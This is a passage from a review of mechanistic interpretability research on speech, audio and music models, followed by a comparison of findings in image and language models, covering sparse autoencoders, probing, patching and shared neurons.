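Clips with weaker activations changed some of these labels. A neuron for "sh" also responded to "ch" and "j", and one for a hard "c" also responded to "g". Reid calls these neurons polysemantic, but the sounds in each group are very similar, so each neuron may detect one broader kind of sound, unlike the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

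*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova et al., 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of Whisper small and HuBERT, a speech model that learns by predicting masked stretches of sound. Each autoencoder had 6,144 features, eight times the width of the layer, with about 50 active per frame. Some features responded to laughter, sighs or sneezes, and two in HuBERT marked the beginning and end of speech. No single feature reliably detected breathing or animal sounds.

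To test for phonemes, the researchers labelled a feature with a phoneme if more than half of the frames that activated the feature contained that phoneme. They counted a frame as correct if at least one active feature had the right label, which gave 92% accuracy for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. This test is generous because dozens of features can be active at once and only one has to match.

Removing a sound was harder than detecting it. The team had to delete 1,152 features, 19% of the dictionary, to erase the spoken letter "A" almost completely. Recognition of the other vowels stayed fairly stable until the team had deleted more than 27% of the dictionary. The features therefore separate the vowels to some degree, but they are far from one feature per sound.

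The dictionaries were also less stable than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, more than half of the features reappear when training starts from different random weights. This was true of layers 10 and 12 in HuBERT, but only 7% of features reappeared in layer 1 and 29% in layer 4. At most 3% of HuBERT's features had a counterpart in Whisper, which is weak support for the idea that different models learn the same features.

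### Where the words are, and what the decoder adds

Attention in Whisper's encoder is mostly local. Reid tested this on a clip from a talk show by letting each frame attend only to the k frames on either side. With k = 75, or 1.5 seconds each way, the transcript was recognisable but had lost its opening words and contained several errors. With k = 20 only three words were left, and with k = 10 there were none. Each layer can move information another k frames, so even with k = 75 information could still travel further than 1.5 seconds.

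Reid ran a more direct test by cutting words out of the encoder's output. Replacing the frames for the first second with frames from an empty recording removed the opening words "hot ones" from the transcript. Replacing half a second in the middle removed "answer hot questions" and left the other words unchanged. Neo and colleagues found that LLaVA stores information about small objects in a similarly local way.

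Whisper's decoder can also continue text without any sound. When Reid gave it an empty recording and a first word, its most likely next words were common continuations of that word. Neurons in its first layer responded to words about food, to numbers, or to verbs for moving things. Whisper was never trained on text alone, so it must have learned these patterns from transcripts.

*Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman et al., 2025) examines the encoder's earlier layers with an "encoder lens", which applies the usual final normalisation to an intermediate layer's output and passes it to the decoder, skipping the remaining encoder layers. In Whisper large-v3, the first 22 of the 32 encoder layers mostly gave empty transcripts or punctuation. Later layers sometimes gave a correct beginning followed by fluent but made-up text. When a speaker said "Yes, I need repose", layer 26 gave "Yes,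 I need to go to the bathroom". Around layer 30, about 60% of the transcripts fell into repetition, and only the last two layers gave fluent, correct transcripts.

The same method gave different results for Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound. Its last five encoder layers gave accurate transcripts, while earlier ones often gave stock phrases. "Kids are talking by the door", probably a sentence from the training data, came up for 390 of 400 recordings. According to Glazer and colleagues, Qwen2-Audio uses Whisper large-v3's encoder unchanged, so the difference must come from what follows the encoder. Layer 15 may therefore have information about the words even when its transcript is empty, because Whisper's decoder may be unable to use that information in the form it takes at that layer.

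Whisper's encoder seems to handle meaning as well as sound. Glazer and colleagues tested this by making 700 recordings in which an unexpected word sounds like an expected one, such as "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of them. The researchers then replaced the activations of individual components with those from a recording of white noise, which led Whisper to write the spoken word in 136 of these cases. Changes to the encoder corrected 130 errors, and changes to the decoder corrected 126.

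They concluded that the encoder also carries expectations about meaning. But the totals imply that in 120 cases a change on either side was enough, so the experiment doesn't locate the source of the error. Almost any disturbance might change a close decision between two similar words. To rule this out, researchers would need to know how often the same changes turn a correct word into a wrong one.

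Glazer and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish categories of spoken words, such as fruits and clothing. Accuracy averaged 85.6% in the last encoder layer. Country names were the easiest to identify, perhaps partly because many end in the same sounds.

### Invented and repeated speech

Whisper sometimes writes fluent sentences for recordings that contain no speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the training data, in which silence, noise or music could come with unrelated text. Whisper has a filter for such cases, based on its estimated probability of no speech and its confidence in the transcript. In their tests, the filter in Whisper large-v3 missed 87% of recordings without speech.

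The decoder's internal states are more informative than the filter. Glazer and colleagues chose non-speech sounds that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words, and their probes still separated these sounds from speech perfectly in layers 10 to 28. However, the probes used the state at the end of the transcript, so they could have detected something typical of invented text rather than the absence of speech.

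Aparin, Popov and colleagues tried to prevent the errors by steering the encoder with the *AudioSAE* dictionaries. They trained a classifier to predict from the feature strengths z whether a recording would get past the filter, and selected the features with the largest weights. Then they changed the strengths to

z′ = z + α s ⊙ z̄,

where z̄ holds each feature's average strength and α sets the size of the change. The entries of s are −1 for selected features that predict invented speech, +1 for selected features that predict its absence, and 0 for the rest. For large-v3 they changed only ten features.

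The table compares this fix with others for large-v3. Activation steering adds the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of recording. Calm-Whisper, an earlier method, removes or retrains a few attention heads in the decoder.

| Repair | City sounds that pass as speech | Word errors, clear English | Word errors, harder English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
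| Activation steering | 90.2% | 4.1% | 6.7% |
| SAE steering, last layer | 30.7% | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Calm-Whisper, heads removed | 24.1% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Calm-Whisper, heads retrained | 15.5% | 2.2% | 4.1% |

SAE steering did much better than adding the average difference, a comparison Joseph and colleagues did not make in their work on CLIP. Retraining the heads did even better, but Calm-Whisper has an advantage here because it chose its heads using the same collection of city sounds.

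SAE steering made transcription much less accurate in other languages. On one Chinese test, it raised the share of wrong characters from 9% to 43%. The SAE had not been trained on Chinese speech, and the method replaces the encoder's activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. Stevens and colleagues avoided this loss of information in their image experiments by adding the reconstruction error back.

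A low rate of invented speech can also mean that the model has stopped working. When the team steered the first layer of Whisper small, fewer than 1% of the recordings without speech got past the filter, but the word error rate on clear English rose to 124%.

Repetition in Whisper's transcripts seems to have a narrow cause. Glazer and colleagues collected 102 recordings for which Whisper tended to repeat itself, and replaced activations in the decoder with ones from a clean recording. Changing cross-attention in layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76% of cases, and layer 18 accounted for another 13%. Changing a single head in layer 18, one of 640, stopped it in 78%. Changes to self-attention or the MLPs had no measurable effect. This is good evidence that repetition depends on how the decoder uses the audio, but a transcript that stops repeating isn't necessarily correct.

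### Concepts in music generators

In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on MusicGen, a transformer that generates music from a text prompt. They kept only features that were active in between 1% and 25% of the test clips. The largest dictionaries had 65,536 features, of which at most 2,344 met this criterion. Some of the features they kept matched familiar categories, such as taiko drums or baroque harpsichord. Others matched patterns with no standard name, such as a single instrument holding a single note.

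The researchers tested the features by steering, adding one feature's direction at a time while the model generated music for the prompt "Simple melody". They measured similarity with CLAP, a counterpart of CLIP for sound and text. Depending on the dictionary, between 15% and 35% of the features moved the music closer to the clips that activated them most. This result is weak because even an arbitrary change would sometimes increase the similarity.

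Better evidence came from a listening test in which ten people heard a clip that represented a feature and chose the best match from three versions of the generated music: unsteered, steered with the feature, and steered in a random direction. They chose the version steered with the feature 66 times out of 100, and each of the others 17 times. But Singh and colleagues drew these features from the 50 that had steered best, so the result shows that some features work, but not that most do.

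Other generators work on compressed representations of sound. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (Paek, Zang and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs to follow pitch, timbre and loudness as the model DiffRhythm generates a piece.

### Sound inside a language model

Audio language models pass an encoder's frames to a language model, much as LLaVA passes image tokens. *AudioLens* (Yang, Ho et al., 2025) applied the logit lens to three of these models. The prompts ended in phrases such as "The speaker's gender is", with similar ones for language, emotion and animal sounds. The researchers checked at each layer whether the right answer scored highest among the possible ones.

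This score generally rose with depth when a model answered correctly, and rose and then fell when it answered wrongly. The scores had to differ at the last layer, because Yang and colleagues sorted the recordings by that layer's answer. But the peak in the middle layers for wrong answers means that the right answer was sometimes ahead before later layers reversed it. Adding a middle layer's state to a later layer improved DeSTA2's recognition of animals by 16.3% in relative terms. Its accuracy had averaged only 18.7% across the prompts, so the gain was probably about three percentage points.

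Blocking the last token from the audio usually lowered accuracy sharply. The words before it, such as "gender", had therefore not collected enough information for the answer. Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with activation patching. They replaced the recording with silence, restored the text tokens' states from the original run, and measured

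recovery = (P_patched − P_silence) / (P_original − P_silence),

where P is the probability of the right answer. If silence lowers P from 0.9 to 0.1 and patching raises it to 0.7, the recovery is 0.75. It was highest at the last token in every model. In the two Qwen models, patching had almost no effect before the final third of the layers, while in Voxtral it worked much earlier.

Replacing a recording with silence removes the words and the voice along with the property being studied. To study gender, a narrower comparison would use the same sentence spoken by someone of a different gender.

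When a recording and a text disagree, models often follow the text. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) gave models a recording and a written version that differed in one fact, such as whether someone had married two or three times. Qwen2-Audio followed the text in about 70% of cases when the text came last, but in only about half when the recording came last. Ultravox mostly followed the text in either order.

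Cho and colleagues then used the method that Nikankin and colleagues had applied to images, and found separate circuits for text and audio. On questions about numbers, removing the text circuit raised the share of answers that followed the audio from 44% to 85% in Qwen2-Audio and from 18% to 95% in Ultravox. They take this to mean that the text circuit actively suppresses the audio. The result shows that the audio information is still usable, but it could also occur without suppression. If the text circuit adds 3 to one answer's score and the audio circuit adds 2 to another's, the model gives the answer that follows the text. Removing the text circuit would make it give the one that follows the audio, even though neither circuit affected the other.

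Back-patching, which copies later audio states into earlier layers, raised the average share of answers that followed the audio from 35% to 46%.

*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) describes a benchmark on which six models consistently relied more on a speaker's words than on tone of voice. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) argues that such models encode the melody and rhythm of speech but underuse them. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in three models, switching off neurons selected for one emotion mainly harmed recognition of that emotion.

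### Why sound is harder to study

A researcher can look over a page of photographs at once but has to listen to recordings one after another. Singh and colleagues estimate that listening to ten 10-second clips for each of 655 features, only 1% of one large dictionary, would take 18.2 hours, not counting time to think.

Automatic labels help less with audio than with images. In the *AudioSAE* study, a captioning model trained mainly on music and other sounds described a feature for the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking". Audio also has few substitutes for feature visualization. Reid used only recordings from a dataset and left optimised sounds for future work.

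Audio is also hard to interpret because it unfolds over time. A person can't recognize much in a 20-millisecond frame, and a melody or an accent extends over hundreds of frames. Speech sounds also blend together without clear boundaries. Many of these studies average the activations over a whole clip, which discards the order of events. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead trains on each frame separately. Patching is difficult too, because two people saying the same sentence rarely reach the same word in the same frame.

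There is much less evidence about speech and audio models than about image models. Chen and colleagues note that interpretability research on audio still relies heavily on observation without intervention. Most of the detailed results come from a few models, especially Whisper, and some of the numbers are uncertain. For example, Glazer and colleagues report 97% accuracy for a probe of speakers' accents at layer 22 in their main text, but 79% at layer 20 and 82.5% at layer 25 in their appendix. None of these studies traces a phoneme detector back through the weights to the spectrogram, the way the Circuits group traced curve detectors back to pixels.

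## How findings in image models compare with findings in language models

Interpretability research on language models took many of its ideas from work on image classifiers, but Barez and colleagues note that the early studies of text and images came from communities that often worked apart. Their results are hard to compare because few studies use the same method on both kinds of model.

### Neurons and directions

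Most findings about InceptionV1 concern single neurons, such as the curve detectors. Early research on language models also studied single neurons. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected recurrent networks, an older design that processes text step by step, and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line.

Results for single neurons in transformers are mixed. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee et al. looked for more than 100 features in seven language models, using probes limited to a few neurons at a time. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to one feature of the context, while early layers spread many features over small combinations of neurons. In InceptionV1, by contrast, some of the neurons that are easiest to interpret are in the early layers. This may be because a language model has to recognise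 a huge number of words and phrases at the start, while an image network can begin with a few kinds of edge.

A neuron in a language model can still be very precise. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) used one neuron of Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection of code in several languages. The functions that activated it most were almost exactly the JavaScript ones, with an F1-score of 0.98. A second neuron that also fired on JavaScript scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06. The researchers chose the first neuron because it was selective, so the result doesn't show how common such neurons are.

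Researchers may have shifted from studying neurons to studying directions more because of the transformer architecture than because of language. In InceptionV1, each layer passes its neurons' values directly to the next, whereas a transformer's MLP neurons write into the residual stream, so a list of neurons leaves out much of what passes between layers. Researchers who study vision transformers have also turned to dictionaries of directions. A matched comparison would have people label neurons from image and language transformers of similar size, but no such study seems to have been published.

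### Reading weights and tracing prompts

The weights between two curve detectors in an image model can be viewed as a small picture, and they are the same for every photograph. A language model's weights have no such spatial layout, and attention moves different information for each prompt, so researchers usually start by studying particular prompts.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. In one prompt, lines were at most 50 characters long, and the last line had reached 42 characters, ending in "also called". Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would have brought it to 51, so the model had to start a new line.

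The researchers first drew an attribution graph, which shows how the active dictionary features excite or inhibit one another on a single prompt. Features for the current position and for the width of the previous line activated features for the number of characters remaining. The characters-remaining features and features for the planned word then activated features that predict a line break. Because the graph covers only one prompt, the researchers then tested the explanation on a collection of prose they had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

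Some weights in language models can be interpreted without running the model on a prompt. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared each neuron's output weights with the output vector of every word in the vocabulary. Many neurons in late layers raised or lowered the scores of a coherent set of words. One neuron made whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, less likely. The vocabulary helps researchers interpret these weights much as the pixel grid does for curve detectors in image models. It helps most with neurons whose output goes almost directly to the prediction.

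### Quantities that lie on a curve

The ten curve detectors each respond to a range of orientations, and together they cover most of the circle. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found a similar arrangement for the number of characters in a line. Ten features respond to overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters, and the ranges get wider as the count grows. The researchers compare these features to curve detectors. The matching number, ten, is probably a coincidence.

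They then averaged the model's internal state for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. The ten features could rebuild the curve closely, with small kinks near each feature's direction.

If counts lie on a curve instead of a straight line, a single direction can give a middle count the highest score. On a line with three counts at 1, 2 and 3, a weight w gives scores of w, 2w and 3w, so the middle count can never score highest. If the counts lie on an arc at (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1), the direction (0.71, 0.71) gives scores of about 0.71, 1 and 0.71. Subtracting 0.8 and applying ReLU then leaves a positive value only for the middle count. Giving every count its own dimension would also work, but 150 counts would need 150 dimensions.

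The curve also lets the model compare two counts, the current position in the line and the line width. Some attention heads rotate the position curve so that it lines up with the line-width curve at a certain distance from the end of the line. Several heads that align the curves at different distances together give a precise estimate of the space left.

To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers changed the state a near the end of the aluminum prompt to

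a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where μ_c is the average state for a count of c. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to alter where the model broke the line. Removing them mattered much more when the next token was a line break than when it was anything else.

Listing units separately can make one continuous quantity, such as orientation in an image model or a count in a language model, look like several separate ones. The two quantities have different shapes because orientation runs in a circle, while a count has two ends. Nobody has used the same method to compare how many dimensions each takes up.

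### Do separate models learn the same neurons?

Much of the early evidence for universality in image models consisted of a few neuron families that researchers had found by eye in several networks. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) automated the search across eight image models, including classifiers, CLIP, DINO and three image generators. A generator made 1,600 images, which the other models processed. The researchers counted two neurons from different models as a match if each was among the five neurons in its model whose activations correlated most with the other's, across all images and positions.

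The search typically found about 50 shared concepts, including noses, contours and the colour red. To check them, the researchers adjusted a generator's input until its matched neurons had the same activation maps as their counterparts in another model that was shown a photograph. When the photograph showed a dog and the generator could make only cats, the result was a cat in the same pose. The matched neurons therefore carry information about where things are. However, every shared concept had to exist in a generator, so the search would miss any that only the other models share.

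Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues looked for shared neurons in five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other copies, over 100 million tokens, then subtracted the highest correlation with random mixtures of neurons. They called a neuron universal if this difference averaged more than 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium, or about 1.3%, met that standard. The share was 4.2% in GPT-2 small but 1.3% in the similarly sized Pythia-160M, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

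These universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. Their values were well below zero most of the time, with rare high peaks, much like those of the curve detector 3b:379.

The 2023 image study reports concepts, while the GPT-2 study reports a percentage of neurons, and the two used different standards for a match. Their results therefore don't show that image models share more with one another than language models do. The GPT-2 copies also had the same design and training data, which should have made matches easier to find.

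Dravid, Bahri and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison. They applied one rule to language models of up to 30 billion parameters and image models of up to 5 billion: two neurons match if each is the other's closest counterpart. In both domains, the number of shared neurons R grew with the average number of neurons x as

R = c xᵅ,

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so their share falls to 40% of what it was. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

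The researchers suggest that features compete for a limited number of neurons. The most useful features get neurons nearly to themselves, while the rest share neurons in ways that differ from model to model. A sublinear trend is weak evidence for this theory because the theory's assumptions guarantee such a trend. A better test is its prediction that shared neurons become more selective with scale while other neurons do not. The results matched this prediction in both language and image models, but the researchers measured selectivity differently in each. For language, they measured how strongly a neuron's output favours a few words. For images, they had GPT-5.4 judge whether the 20 images that activated a neuron most had one theme.

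Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that larger image models were no easier to interpret. This may be because they sampled units in general, and most neurons in a large model are not shared.

A neuron can be common to many models without being important. To test whether such neurons matter, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, set neurons to zero in five copies of GPT-2 small. Removing the universal, or shared, neurons, about 5% of the total, changed the predictions substantially. The paper reports that removing all the others had minimal effect. This would mean that GPT-2 hardly needs 95% of its MLP neurons, which is surprising enough to need replication. The same test on an image model would show whether its shared neurons matter as much.

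### Dictionaries

Image dictionaries seem to need more active features than language dictionaries, but Joseph and colleagues didn't match the models, layers or sparsity penalties in their comparison. Reconstruction scores are also hard to compare. Pach and colleagues measured how well their features reconstructed CLIP's activations for individual images, while the ten counting features reconstructed only average activations for a single quantity.

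The discoveries that researchers made with the dictionaries are easier to compare. Gorton's dictionary revealed curve detectors at orientations that no single neuron covered. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues first tried to explain line breaking with probes and patching alone. They made little progress and later realised that they had trained probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly. The dictionary features led them to the right quantities.

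The features also split one curve into many pieces and connections, which the researchers call a "complexity tax". A direct description of the curve was simpler, but finding it took a lot of work and was possible only because they knew what quantity to look for.

Dictionaries have some of the same weaknesses in both domains. Barez and colleagues list features that never fire, duplicate features, and features that change between training runs. Papadimitriou and colleagues also found that features change between training runs with image vectors. A fair comparison would use dictionaries trained on the image tokens and the text tokens of one vision-language model, in the same layer, with the same size and number of active features.

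### Testing explanations

People can take in a page of photographs faster than they can read excerpts of text, which makes it easier to run large human studies on images, such as the one by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel. This difference in speed doesn't show that people understand image features better than text features. There seems to be no published experiment in which people predict the activations of both under equivalent conditions.

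It is easier to change exactly one fact in text than in an image. In the line-breaking prompt, replacing atomic number 13 with 50 changes the expected word from "aluminum" to "tin". The line is still 42 characters long, but the next word now fits. Photographs can rarely be changed this precisely. In *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rudman attributes the shortage of causal research on multimodal models to the lack of good ways to alter images.

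Images are better suited than text to testing how a model responds to a property that varies continuously. The Circuits group could rotate or bend a drawn curve in arbitrarily small steps, while a word can only be replaced by another word. Feature visualization also depends on being able to change an image in small steps.

### Is vision a good testing ground?

*Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph and Neel Nanda, 2024) argues that many methods for interpreting language models carry over to vision transformers because the architectures are so similar. For one photograph, for instance, patching a single attention head changed the prediction from tabby cat to Border collie. The paper leaves open whether that head has the same role in other photographs.

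Joseph also describes where the methods fail. A word in a typical language model can attend only to earlier words, while image patches attend to one another in both directions, so it can be unclear which way information flows. Images also have no standard vocabulary, so a yellow patch on a goldfinch could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal".

A commenter disputed the post's claim that research beyond language was "crucial". The commenter argued that mechanistic interpretability had not yet proved useful for any task in any domain, so the main challenge was to show that it could work at all. They saw no reason to expect that methods good enough for language would fail on images, but accepted work on images as a way to diversify research.

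Another reader replied that some discoveries may be easier to make in image models and still apply to language. Image generators do impressive things at a fraction of the size of comparable language models. The ideal output of an image model is also sometimes known exactly. An image autoencoder should reproduce its input, for example, but nobody knows the ideal probability for each possible next word. People also have names for relatively few visual patterns, so researchers can't just look for concepts they already have, as high-low frequency detectors illustrate.

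Joseph suggested that language may be the special case, because it already divides the world into human categories. But this also makes language features easier to name and check, and a method that relies on those categories may be good enough for language models. Someone who starts from pixels also has to deal with lighting and camera angle before reaching the concepts that matter.

So far, ideas have transferred better than tools. The concepts of polysemantic neurons and families of related features were useful for language models, but feature visualization is hard to apply to words, and activation patching needed new kinds of image pairs. To show that vision is a good testing ground for tools, researchers would have to rank several methods on image models and check whether the ranking holds for language models. The choice of image model would matter because the arguments about size and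 known answers apply mainly to generators and autoencoders, while most detailed research has studied classifiers, CLIP and vision-language models.
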